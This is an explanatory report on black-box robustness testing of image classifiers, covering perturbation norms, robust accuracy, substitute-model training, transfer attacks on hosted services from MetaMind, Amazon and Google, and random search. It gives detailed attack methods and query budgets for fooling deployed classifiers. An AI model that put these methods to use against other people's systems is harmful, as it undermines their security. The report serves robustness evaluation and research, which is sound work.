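# Black-box robustness tests of image classifiers: surrogate models, random search and the location of salient regions

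## What a black-box robustness test measures

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns the name of a category, such as "robin" or "stop sign". Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. They can be very accurate on ordinary photographs and still fail when someone alters a photograph slightly. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported this weakness in 2013. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) recounts one of their cases, in which a change too faint for people to notice made a network label a vehicle an ostrich. Such a picture is usually called an adversarial example, and a classifier is robust to the extent that small changes do not produce one.

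A robustness test searches for adversarial examples. In a white-box test, the tester can read the classifier's internal parameters, while in a black-box test, the tester can only submit images and see the classifier's output, like a customer of an online recognition service. The result of either test is usually a single percentage, whose meaning depends on several definitions.

### Images, scores and distances

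To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents a grey-scale image of *h* by *w* pixels as a vector of *hw* numbers, each between 0 and 1. A colour image needs three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Each handwritten digit in MNIST, a small dataset used in much of the early work, is 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. Inception v3, a network for colour photographs, takes 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers. Ordinary image files store each number at one of 256 levels. On the 0-to-1 scale, the smallest step is therefore 1/255, which is why papers give the sizes of changes as fractions like 4/255.

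The classifier is a function that turns this vector into one score per class, so ten scores for the ten digits and a thousand for ImageNet, the standard large collection of photographs. These raw scores are called logits. The softmax then rescales them into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people usually read as probabilities. The label is the class with the highest score. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) defines the margin, which this report uses throughout, as the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the right class. The margin is negative while the classifier is correct and reaches zero when a wrong class ties with the right one.

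Whether a change counts as "small" depends on how its size is measured, and four measures are in common use. For example, changing a four-pixel image from (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9) to (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5) gives a difference, or perturbation, of δ = (0, 0.3, 0, −0.4). A second perturbation, (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, −0.25), changes every pixel by the same magnitude.

| Norm | What it measures | (0, 0.3, 0, −0.4) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, −0.25) |
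|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of pixels changed | 2 | 4 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L∞ (L-infinity) | largest change to any one pixel | 0.4 | 0.25 |

For a perturbation δ, L1 and L2 are given by the formula ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), with p equal to 1 or 2, and L∞ is its limit as p grows. L0 counts changes and is not strictly a norm. Two perturbations can be equally large in L2 even if one changes a single pixel by more than 0.3 and the other changes more than two pixels by at most 0.3 each. A tester who allows changes of up to 0.3 in L∞ admits only the second, while a tester who allows two altered pixels admits only the first. A robustness figure is therefore nearly meaningless without its norm. L0 counts can also differ, because Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once if any of its three numbers changes,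 whereas an earlier attack counted each colour separately. An image with one pixel altered in all three colours could therefore score 1 or 3. Carlini and Wagner also acknowledge that none of these norms matches human perception perfectly.

### Radius and robust accuracy

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change to an image that the test allows. An adversarial example is a second image that lies within ε of the original in the stated norm and that the classifier labels wrongly, although it labelled the original correctly. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) insist on that last condition in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, and rightly, since an image that the classifier already got wrong needs no attack. An untargeted test accepts any wrong label, while a targeted test requires a particular one, which is harder to achieve.

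The robustness radius of an image is the distance to its nearest adversarial example. It does not depend on a budget. In *Foolbox*, a software package of ready-made attacks, Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) take the average radius over many images as the classifier's robustness. Robust accuracy is the share of images in a test set that the classifier labels correctly, both unchanged and under every change within a fixed budget ε.

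The radii of all the images determine the robust accuracy at every budget, since an image no longer counts as robust once ε reaches its radius. Robust accuracy at a single budget, such as 4/255, does not determine the accuracy at another, such as 8/255. For this reason, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) plotted accuracy against the whole range of budgets in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*. They found that one defended classifier could be more robust than another at a small budget but less robust at a larger one.

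Many studies instead report an attack success rate, which can be misleading if the reader overlooks its denominator. For untargeted attacks, Dong and colleagues divide by the number of images that the classifier originally labels correctly. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 images correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 40 of those 80. The success rate is 50%, and the measured robust accuracy is 40%. The two figures are certain to add up to 100% only if the classifier makes no mistakes on unaltered images.

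### The worst case and the random case

Radius and robust accuracy both concern worst-case changes to an image. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025), a guide to the subject, describes a different measure, the probability of an error when the change is chosen at random. The gap between worst-case and probabilistic robustness can be surprisingly large.

For example, a simple two-class classifier is given a grey image of 784 pixels, none of them near black or white. It multiplies each pixel by a weight of either +*m* or −*m*, adds up the results and a constant, and answers correctly as long as the total is positive. The budget is ε in L∞, so each pixel can change by at most ε. The worst change moves every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the total, which falls by 784ε*m*. If each pixel instead moves up or down by ε at random, with equal probability, the effects mostly cancel,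 and the total typically changes by about √784 = 28 times ε*m*.

Suppose the total for this image starts at 392ε*m*. The worst change brings it to zero with half the budget, so the robustness radius is ε/2 and the image fails the test. A change chosen by coin flips brings the total to zero only if at least 588 of the 784 pixels move the harmful way. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random terms, the probability of that is below 10⁻⁴². A tester who tried a trillion random changes would almost certainly see no error.

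The first half of this argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which proposed that adversarial examples exist mainly because many tiny aligned changes add up. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves for linear classifiers in general that the random noise needed to cause errors at a fixed small rate is larger than the worst-case change by a factor that grows like the square root of the number of dimensions. For Inception's 268,203 input dimensions, the square root is about 518. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the relation to nonlinear classifiers.

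Goodfellow and colleagues experimented on real networks, which are not linear. They trained networks on MNIST digits with random noise added to every pixel, then attacked them with deliberately chosen changes of up to 0.25 per pixel. The error rate was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Training on random noise therefore gave next to no protection against chosen changes, while training on adversarial examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

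The probability of a random error is still worth measuring when nobody is choosing the change, as with a noisy camera. But the measurement needs a stated distribution, because a classifier may cope with one kind of change and not another. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) gives as examples noise that grows in the darker parts of a picture and blur that depends on an object's speed. Sampling also leaves some doubt, since after 10,000 random draws without an error, a tester can claim with 95% confidence only that the error probability is below about 0.03%. That claim would be true for the 784-pixel image above, even though the radius would still be ε/2. Random search, despite its name, belongs with the worst-case tests, because it keeps only the random changes that bring the image closer to an error.

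### Access and cost

The search method depends on how much of the classifier the tester can see. A tester with full access computes gradients. The gradient of a score at a given image has one entry per pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which the score would rise or fall if that value increased. A single computation therefore gives the direction in which to change every pixel.

A tester who sees only the classifier's scores has to try a change and check how the scores move. If a patch of an image is made brighter and the probability of "robin" drops from 0.98 to 0.91, the change helped. A tester who sees only the label gets "robin" both before and after the change, and learns almost nothing. Label-only attacks get around this by starting from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moving along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original. Dong and colleagues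 call attacks that use scores score-based and attacks that use only labels decision-based. They add a transfer-based setting, in which the tester attacks a substitute classifier and hopes that the results carry over. All three are called "black-box", though Dong and colleagues assume that the tester in the transfer-based setting has the original training data, which is more than most outsiders have.

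Researchers measure the effort a black-box test takes in queries, where one query means submitting an image and receiving the output. A tester who sees only the scores can recover a gradient by changing each number in the image slightly, one at a time, and recording how the score changes. For an image of 268,203 numbers, this takes 268,204 queries, one for the unaltered image and one for each change, and gives the gradient at only a single point. A white-box tester gets the same information from one forward and one backward pass through the network. Most black-box methods are designed to avoid needing so many queries.

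A robustness result should therefore state the query limit as well as the perturbation budget. Dong and colleagues also plot accuracy against the number of queries or iterations. They reason that a classifier is more resistant if an attack needs 100 iterations to defeat it rather than 10, even if accuracy ends at zero in both cases. Robust accuracy as defined above ignores this difference because it depends only on whether an adversarial example exists. The number of queries needed to find one matters to anyone who pays for each query.

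### The white-box yardsticks

Four white-box attacks serve as points of comparison for black-box tests. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), where J is the loss (the error that training tries to reduce), θ is the network's parameters and y is the correct label. Every pixel moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this with a smaller step, recomputing the gradient each time and pulling the image back whenever it leaves the budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) ran PGD from many random starting points. The Jacobian saliency attack (JSMA) of Papernot and colleagues tries to alter few pixels rather than all of them slightly. It computes how every class score responds to every pixel, changes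 the pair of pixels that most raises the target class's score while lowering the others, and repeats. On MNIST digits it reached its target in 97.10% of cases and altered 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. The attack of Carlini and Wagner looks for the smallest change δ that works by minimising ‖δ‖ + c·f(x + δ), where f is a penalty that falls to zero once the target class has the highest score. It also searches for the smallest weight c that still yields an adversarial example.

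Formal verification instead bounds the radius from below, by proving that no adversarial example exists within some distance of the input.

### Why an attack errs in one direction

A successful attack produces an image that anyone can resubmit to confirm the wrong label and measure the distance to the original. A failed attack doesn't show whether no adversarial example exists within the budget or the search missed one. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) note in *RobustBlack* that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no known method does it efficiently in general. The distance an attack finds is an upper bound on the true radius, and measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

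A black-box test overestimates robustness when it misses adversarial examples. Suppose a classifier labels three images correctly, and their nearest adversarial examples lie at distances of 2/255, 6/255 and 12/255. At a budget of 8/255, adversarial examples exist for the first two images but not the third, so the true robust accuracy is 1/3. If the test finds the example for the first image but misses the one for the second, it reports 2/3. It cannot report less than 1/3, because there is no adversarial example within 8/255 of the third image. The test can also overestimate the average radius. If it eventually finds an error for the second image at 10/255, the average comes out at 8/255 instead of the true 6.7/255.

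A test that uses weak attacks can greatly overestimate a network's robustness. Defensive distillation, a way of training networks, cut the success rate of the attacks then available from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner later attacked distilled networks with their own methods and found an adversarial example for every image they tried, which showed that the low success rate was due to the weakness of the earlier attacks.

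Running the same attack for longer does not always help. Doldo and colleagues observed that PGD with a fixed step often ends up cycling between a few points on the edge of the allowed region, after which more iterations cannot change the result. Restarting from a different point is a better use of computation. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence that further gradient-based search would find little more on those images, though they note that it does not rule out an isolated point with a much higher loss.

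Rauber and colleagues advise running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest change that any of them finds. The minimum of several upper bounds is still an upper bound, but a tighter one. How much tighter depends on whether the attacks differ in kind, because searches that all follow the gradient can all miss the same example, especially where gradient masking has made the gradient useless. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) supports this with an attack that often gave lower robust accuracy than established methods did. Where it did not, its figure was within 5.0% of the lowest that any of them had reached.

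The measured robust accuracy is an upper bound only if every error the tester counts is real. An attack that treats pixels as continuous numbers may find an image that no file can store, and the wrong label may vanish once the pixels are rounded to the nearest 1/255. Carlini and Wagner therefore round the image before counting the error. The budget must also be small enough that the altered image still shows the same thing, because a classifier that reads "8" is correct if the attack has turned a "3" into an "8". The bound applies only to the images tested. Dong and colleagues drew 1,000 images at random from ImageNet's validation set. With a sample of that size and a robust accuracy near 50%, sampling alone gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and the estimate may be too high or too low.

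## Training a substitute classifier and attacking the copy

A tester who sees only labels cannot compute the classifier's gradient, but can compute the gradient of a different classifier that behaves like it. An adversarial example made for the second classifier often misleads the first one too, which is called transfer. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used transfer for a black-box test in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They had the tested classifier label a set of images, trained their own network, called a substitute, on those labels, and attacked the substitute with white-box methods. The substitute imitates the tested classifier over the whole range of inputs, whereas some other methods fit a linear model around a single image.

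Researchers already knew that adversarial examples transfer between networks, but in their experiments they trained the second network on a large labelled dataset. Papernot and colleagues needed about a hundred images to start training their substitute classifier.

### Growing a training set from a hundred images

The most thorough way to copy a classifier would be to submit every possible image. For a 28 by 28 picture with 256 grey levels there are 256⁷⁸⁴ of them, so the tester has to choose. Papernot and colleagues tried random noise, but the substitutes trained on it did not learn the task, probably because noise looks nothing like a digit. They settled on a procedure that starts from real images and alters them:

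1. Collect a small seed set, such as ten pictures of each digit.
2. Choose a type of network that suits the task. For images this is usually a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture.
3. Submit the images to the tested classifier and record its labels.
4. Train the substitute on the labelled images.
5. Make one new image from each image in the set, then return to step 3 with the enlarged set.

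After a few rounds the tester stops and attacks the substitute. The new images in step 5 come from this formula:

S₍ρ₊₁₎ = {x + λ · sgn(J_F(x)[Õ(x)]) : x ∈ S_ρ} ∪ S_ρ

Here S_ρ is the set of images after ρ rounds, F is the substitute, and Õ(x) is the label the tested classifier gave image x. J_F(x) is the substitute's Jacobian, a table with one row per class and one column per pixel. Each entry is the rate at which that class's score changes with that pixel. The formula uses the signs of the entries in the row for Õ(x) to move each pixel up or down by λ. With λ = 0.1, a pixel at 0.50 goes to 0.60 if brightening it raises the substitute's score for that label, and to 0.40 if brightening it lowers the score. The last term keeps the old images in the set.

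The step resembles FGSM, but a positive λ raises the score of the assigned class, whereas FGSM lowers the score of the correct class. Labelling the new image with the tested classifier shows whether the substitute gives it the same label. If the labels differ, the next round of training corrects the substitute on that image.

Papernot and colleagues got better copies when they reversed the sign of λ every few rounds. They suggest that repeated steps in one direction push pixels past black or white, where the program has to clip them. In one comparison, a substitute network agreed with the tested network on 78.01% of test images after nine rounds with a fixed λ, and on 89.28% when the sign alternated.

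### What the copy costs

Each round doubles the substitute's training set, and only the new images need labels, so running ρ rounds from n initial images requires n·2^ρ queries in total. With 100 initial images, that is 6,400 queries after six rounds and 102,400 after ten.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, reduced the number of queries with reservoir sampling, which draws κ items at random from a list in a single pass. The program keeps the first κ images, then uses each later image, the i-th in the list, to replace a random kept image with probability κ/i, so every image is equally likely to be selected. The first σ rounds double the set as before. Each later round alters only κ images, so the total after ρ rounds is n·2^σ + κ(ρ − σ) queries. With n = 100, σ = 3 and κ = 400, six rounds require 100·8 + 400·3 = 2,000 queries.

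| Rounds completed | Queries with doubling | Queries with reservoir sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 800 | 800 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 1,600 |
| 6 | 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 3,600 |

Reservoir sampling saves queries but lowers the copy's agreement with the tested network from 89.28% of images to 82.90%. That is still higher than the original method achieved with many more queries.

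The tester makes these queries only once, however many images the test covers. After the substitute is trained, each attacked image needs one further query to check whether the tested classifier errs. Recovering a gradient by changing one pixel at a time would take 785 queries for a single MNIST digit, and would need scores. Training the substitute takes few queries because it only has to resemble the tested classifier. Papernot and colleagues trained substitutes with over 100,000 parameters on 2,000 queries. They contrast this with an earlier attempt to recover a small network's 2,225 parameters exactly, which took 108,200 queries.

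### Classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google

In 2016 several companies let customers upload labelled data, trained a classifier on it automatically and answered queries about new images. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits to one of them, MetaMind. After 36 hours they had access to a classifier with 94.97% accuracy on held-out digits, but they could see only the labels it assigned.

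Papernot and colleagues trained two substitutes over six rounds. One started from 150 MNIST test images. The other started from 100 digits they had written themselves on a laptop trackpad, to rule out that the method worked only when the seed came from the same collection as the target's training data. The substitutes were mediocre classifiers, with accuracies of 81.20% and 67.00%. Papernot and colleagues then ran FGSM on them with a budget of 0.3 in L∞ and submitted the altered images to MetaMind's classifier, which mislabelled 84.24% of those from the first substitute and 78.72% of those from the second. The errors also followed a pattern. At a budget of 0.25, the classifier classified 89% of the altered 3s as 8s.

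The tests on Amazon's and Google's services used the same digits and budget, with a seed of 100 images. The substitutes were either neural networks or logistic regressions, simple models that weight each pixel, add up the results and convert the totals into probabilities. The table gives the share of 10,000 altered digits that each hosted classifier mislabelled.

| Queries used for training | Amazon, network substitute | Amazon, logistic substitute | Google, network substitute | Google, logistic substitute |
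|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |
| 2,000 (alternating λ, reservoir sampling) | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |

Amazon's documentation later showed that its service trained a logistic regression, which explains why a logistic substitute did so well with only 800 queries. Google had not disclosed its method. Papernot and colleagues also added adversarial examples to the training data and had Google's service train a new classifier. The new classifier did no better, mislabelling 94.2% of fresh adversarial examples after three rounds of copying and all of them after six.

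The rates make the services look more vulnerable than they are. They include images that the classifiers got wrong before the attack, about 8% of the test set for Amazon and Google. The budget of 0.3 is also large, nearly five times the 16/255 that is common in current work on photographs. In a calibration experiment on their own classifier, Papernot and colleagues found that raising the budget from 0.25 to 0.5 increased the share of examples that transferred from 22.35% to 85.22%. But a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could be robust at that budget.

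Researchers who build both the tested classifier and the copy know how each works and can tune one to the other without noticing. Testing a hosted classifier guards against this. MetaMind, Amazon and Google chose how to train the classifiers that Papernot and colleagues attacked, and the researchers could query them only once training had finished. The experiments also showed that the labels a real interface returns are enough for the attack to work. They did not show that someone could attack another customer's system, since the researchers had trained these classifiers on their own accounts, with data they had chosen. Nor did they test whether an operator would notice thousands of odd queries. Papernot and colleagues plausibly argue that an attacker could spread the queries over several accounts, but they did not try it.

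Attack results are easier to explain in a laboratory, where researchers can inspect their own classifier. To study defensive distillation, for example, Papernot and colleagues had to train the distilled networks themselves. FGSM failed when they ran it directly on those networks, because distillation flattens the gradient near the training images. The same attack succeeded when they used an ordinary substitute, which had usable gradients, to make the adversarial images. Attacking a substitute can therefore reveal errors that a white-box attack misses because of gradient masking. Adversarially trained networks are a harder case, discussed below in the comparisons with white-box attacks.

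### Why an example made for one classifier misleads another

The 784-pixel linear classifier from the previous section shows how good a copy has to be. It multiplies each pixel by +*m* or −*m*, and its total for the image in question starts at 392ε*m*. Suppose a tester's copy has the right weight sign for a share *q* of the pixels. An FGSM step on the copy moves those pixels in the direction that lowers the total and the rest in the direction that raises it, so the total falls by (2*q* − 1)·784ε*m*.

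When *q* is 1, the total falls as far as in the white-box worst case. If *q* is one half, the copy is no better than chance and the total does not change. The classifier errs once the total has fallen by 392ε*m*, which happens at *q* = 0.75. The copy can therefore be wrong about a quarter of the pixels and still produce an adversarial example that transfers within the budget.

The less accurate copy requires a larger change to the image. With *q* = 0.75, the transferred example first fools the classifier at distance ε, although the true robustness radius is ε/2. In general, a transfer test of this classifier overestimates the radius by a factor of 1/(2*q* − 1), which is 1.25 if the copy is right for 90% of the pixels and 5 if it is right for 60%.

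Real networks are not linear, but Papernot and colleagues found that the signs of their gradients agree in a similar way. They computed the loss gradients of a tested network and of each substitute on MNIST digits and used a chi-square test to check whether the signs were independent. The statistic was between 61,403 and 88,813 for the substitutes, compared with 596 for two sets of random signs. The signs agreed most often for pixels in the middle of the picture, where the digit is, and agreement there grew as the substitute went through more rounds. This is good evidence that the gradients are related, but the statistic is a poor predictor of how many of a substitute's examples will transfer. The substitute with the highest value had a transfer rate of 61.17%, while the one with the lowest had a rate of 75.74%.

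According to Demontis and colleagues (2018), as summarised by Cox and Bunzel (2025) in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, transfer depends on the size of the tested classifier's gradients, how well the surrogate's gradients align with them, and how variable the loss that the attacker maximises is. In the linear example, *m* corresponds to the gradient's size and *q* to the alignment. Cox and Bunzel also cite Tramèr and colleagues (2017), who found that transferable examples can fill a connected region of about 25 dimensions around an image. The more dimensions such regions have, the more likely the regions of two classifiers are to overlap.

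### Architecture and training data

The substitute's architecture seems to affect transfer more than Papernot and colleagues suggest when they call its effect limited. They built nine substitutes for a convolutional network trained on MNIST and attacked each with FGSM at a budget of 0.4. When the substitute had the same architecture as the tested network, 75.74% of its adversarial examples transferred. The rate was 61.17% to 65.95% for the other convolutional substitutes and 43.48% to 54.45% for the three without convolutional layers. A tester who picks the wrong family of network could therefore miss a good part of the errors that a better choice would have found.

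A substitute's accuracy is a weak guide to how well its adversarial examples transfer to the target classifier. Using images of 43 kinds of German traffic sign, Papernot and colleagues trained two substitutes that each reached 71.42% accuracy and a third, from a smaller seed set, that reached 60.12%. The third substitute's examples transferred at least as well as the others'.

*Transferability in Machine Learning* extends the comparison to models other than neural networks. At a budget of 0.25, a support vector machine (a model that separates classes with the widest possible gap) mislabelled 91.43% of the examples made for a logistic regression, and a decision tree mislabelled 87.42% of them. A neural network was the hardest to mislead, mislabelling between 0.82% and 38.27% of examples depending on which model they were made for. The comparison is uneven, though, because the method for attacking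 decision trees made much smaller changes than the other methods.

Some pairings fail at the copying stage. Substitute networks agreed with a decision tree on only about 48% of test images. Support vector machines trained as substitutes for a neural network did even worse, agreeing with it on 11.98% of images, hardly more than random guessing among ten digits would achieve.

The substitute and the target need not be trained on the same images. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow split the MNIST training set into five separate parts of 10,000 digits and trained a model of each type on each part. At least 49% of the adversarial examples made for one neural network also misled each of the others. For logistic regressions, the figure was over 94%. All five parts came from the same collection, so the experiment leaves open how different the sources of data can be.

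### Robust networks as sources

Adversarial training changes what a network learns, which may affect how well its adversarial examples transfer. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 network architectures adversarially and obtained standard versions of the same architectures. Their transfer test used four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as targets, each in both versions. They used each source to alter 2,000 ImageNet photographs, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The attack averages gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph. They then measured the targets' accuracy on the altered photographs, with lower accuracy indicating better transfer.

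| Source of the examples | Accuracy of adversarially trained targets | Accuracy of standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | 64.3% | 78.3% |
| Standard networks | 48.09% | 32.88% |
| Adversarially trained networks | 13.16% | 26.58% |

Comparing the other rows with the first, which averages the accuracies that Awad and colleagues list for each target, shows how much accuracy each kind of source removes. The choice of source matters most against adversarially trained targets, where standard sources lower accuracy by 16 points and adversarially trained ones by 51. Against standard targets the losses are 45 and 52 points, so adversarially trained sources have only a modest advantage. Standard sources did better in five of the 32 pairings with standard targets, including some between close relatives, such as the small and large versions of DenseNet, EfficientNet and the vision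 transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another.

Awad and colleagues think that adversarial training leads a network to use features that many networks share. In their pictures, an adversarially trained DenseNet relies on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the standard version relies on patches of feather and background. This would explain the results, but a few pictures are weak evidence for a general mechanism.

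They also describe the result as a security paradox, in which defending one network endangers others. The experiment does not fully support this claim. The "robust" networks were trained against changes of up to 2/255 but attacked with changes of up to 16/255. White-box PGD at 5/255 already left none of them with more than 13% accuracy, so the transferred attack at 16/255 did not break a defence that would otherwise have held. An adversarially trained surrogate belongs in the test, especially if the tested classifier may also have had adversarial training.

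### The attack on the surrogate

A stronger white-box attack does not necessarily transfer better. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared many published transfer attacks under the same conditions. The attacks could change each of 1,000 photographs by at most 16/255 in L∞, and most comparisons used a single convolutional network, ResNet-50, as the surrogate. The attacks did not query the tested networks while generating the adversarial examples. The table shows how often five of the attacks caused an error in ResNet-50 and in four other networks, two of them convolutional (VGG-16 and Inception-v3) and two of them vision transformers (ViT and Swin).

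| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| FGSM, ten small steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

Ten-step FGSM misleads ResNet-50 almost every time, twice as often as one-step FGSM, but the images it produces mislead each of the other networks less often. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Each extra step exploits details of ResNet-50's gradient that other networks do not share. Momentum improves transfer because the attack follows a running average of past gradients, in which some of those details cancel out. MEF searches for changes that still cause a high loss when the image moves a little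 further in any direction. OPS computes its gradients over many transformed and randomly perturbed versions of the image.

Attacking several surrogates together works for a similar reason. Using four convolutional networks instead of ResNet-50 alone raised the error rate under a basic momentum attack from 14.5% to 32.2% on ViT and from 28.1% to 65.3% on Swin.

Targeted errors remain much harder to transfer than untargeted ones. L2T, the best of nine attacks based on transforming the image, produced the chosen wrong label in 80.5% of cases on VGG-16 and 41.5% on ViT, with 300 steps per image. When any wrong label counted, it succeeded in 95.1% and 63.2% of cases with only ten steps.

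The benchmark also showed that several newer attacks did worse than an older one. This had gone unnoticed because the inventors of the newer attacks had compared them with weak alternatives. The benchmark's success rates need careful interpretation because they count every wrong label, including those on images that the tested network would have mislabelled without an attack.

### Ready-made surrogates with a few queries

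Many networks trained on ImageNet are free to download, so a tester of a similar classifier can skip training a copy and use the queries to choose among surrogates. Cai and colleagues proposed such a method, BASES, in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022). It runs PGD on a weighted combination of up to 20 networks and submits the resulting image to the tested classifier. It then makes two more images, one with a single weight slightly raised and one with that weight lowered, and keeps whichever brings the classifier closer to the desired error. The search therefore covers at most 20 weights instead of the many thousands of numbers in the image. Cai and colleagues reported targeted success rates above 90% on ImageNet networks, with about three queries per image.

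*Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto, 2022) describes a method that moves the image a small step along the surrogate's gradient, submits the result to the tested classifier and keeps the step if the classifier's margin rises. If the surrogate's gradients stop helping, the method uses the surrogate to draw random directions instead. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and VGG-16 as the tested network, it caused an error in 99.9% of images and needed a median of six queries.

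How easy these attacks are depends on what the tester already has. Both methods in their basic form need the tested classifier's scores, which Papernot and colleagues did not use. Both also need surrogates already trained for the same task, and in the ImageNet experiments the surrogates were trained on the same photographs as the tested network. Cai and colleagues also tried BASES on Google's Cloud Vision service, whose training data they did not have, and reported untargeted errors for 91% of images with 2.9 queries per image. Shared training data is therefore not essential for everyday photographs. For more specialized classifiers, such as one for faulty machine parts, there may be no surrogate to download, and the tester would have to collect a seed set and expand it.

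### Choosing surrogates to estimate a risk

The results so far depend so heavily on the surrogate that a single one is a poor basis for a robustness figure. Cox and Bunzel consider an organisation that wants to estimate, before release, how vulnerable its classifier is to transferred attacks. The organisation cannot test every possible surrogate, so they propose choosing some that resemble the classifier and some that do not.

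Cox and Bunzel measure the resemblance between two networks by centered kernel alignment (CKA). Both networks process the same images, and for each network the tester records how similar its internal activations are for every pair of images. CKA compares the two records and gives a score between 0 and 1. Most convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57 against each other, with a median of about 0.45. Cox and Bunzel suggest a threshold of about 0.55 for similar surrogates and 0.35 for dissimilar ones. They ask for at least one surrogate from each group and more than two in total, preferably five or more. A regression would then estimate risk from the measured transfer rates.

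Deliberately varying the surrogates is a sound idea and fits the gain that Wang and colleagues got from attacking four networks together. But Cox and Bunzel report no experiment, so nobody yet knows whether surrogates chosen this way find more errors than the same number chosen at random. Their upper threshold is also close to the top of the usual range, which may leave few candidates. CKA requires the tested classifier's internal activations, which the developer has, but an outside tester would have to choose surrogates without them.

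### When nothing transfers

As with any attack, a success proves that the target classifier makes an error, however crude the copy was, but a failure does not prove that the classifier is robust. A transfer test can also fail because the copy's gradient pointed the wrong way or because the attack fitted the copy too closely.

Wang and colleagues' figures for ViT show how much the choice of attack can change a robustness estimate, since the photographs, budget and surrogate were the same throughout. A tester who used ten steps of FGSM would have found errors in 7.5% of the images and put ViT's robust accuracy at 92.5%. With OPS, the estimate would have been 9.4%. Both are valid upper bounds on robust accuracy, but the tester could not have told from the FGSM result that its bound was so loose, since that attack succeeded on the surrogate 99.6% of the time.

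Checking how often the copy agrees with the tested classifier on fresh images catches the worst copies, such as the support vector machines that matched 12% of a network's labels. But a copy that agrees on ordinary images may still have different gradients, and a tester who sees only outputs cannot check this without making the queries that the copy was supposed to save.

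## Random and greedy search around one image

A tester who has no good surrogate can alter the image, submit it to the classifier and see how the scores change. There are two ways to use random changes. Random sampling starts every trial from the original image and ignores earlier results. Random search starts each trial from the best image so far and keeps a change only if it brings the classifier closer to an error.

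The 784-pixel linear classifier from the first section starts with a total of 392ε*m* and errs once the total reaches zero. Changing all the pixels at random almost never causes an error. But a random search could take the pixels one at a time in random order, raise each by ε, and lower it by ε instead if the total went up. Each pixel takes one or two queries, 1.5 on average, and reduces the total by ε*m*, so the total reaches zero after 392 pixels, or about 590 queries. The search needs scores because the label does not change until the last of these 392 pixels.

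### Sampling for critical pixels

*Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016) begins with random sampling. Its algorithm, RandAdv, picks a random pixel, changes it strongly and checks whether the classifier now mislabels the image. It then restores the pixel and repeats. The paper defines a pixel as critical if changing it alone causes an error. The share of trials that end in an error is an unbiased estimate of the share of critical pixels, and RandAdv needs only the classifier's labels to compute it.

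The networks in these experiments take normalised images, whose values range from a negative minimum to a positive maximum. RandAdv replaces each colour value *v* of the chosen pixel with *p* · sgn(*v*), where *p* sets the strength of the change. A pixel therefore counts as critical only for this change, because a different colour in the same place might have another effect.

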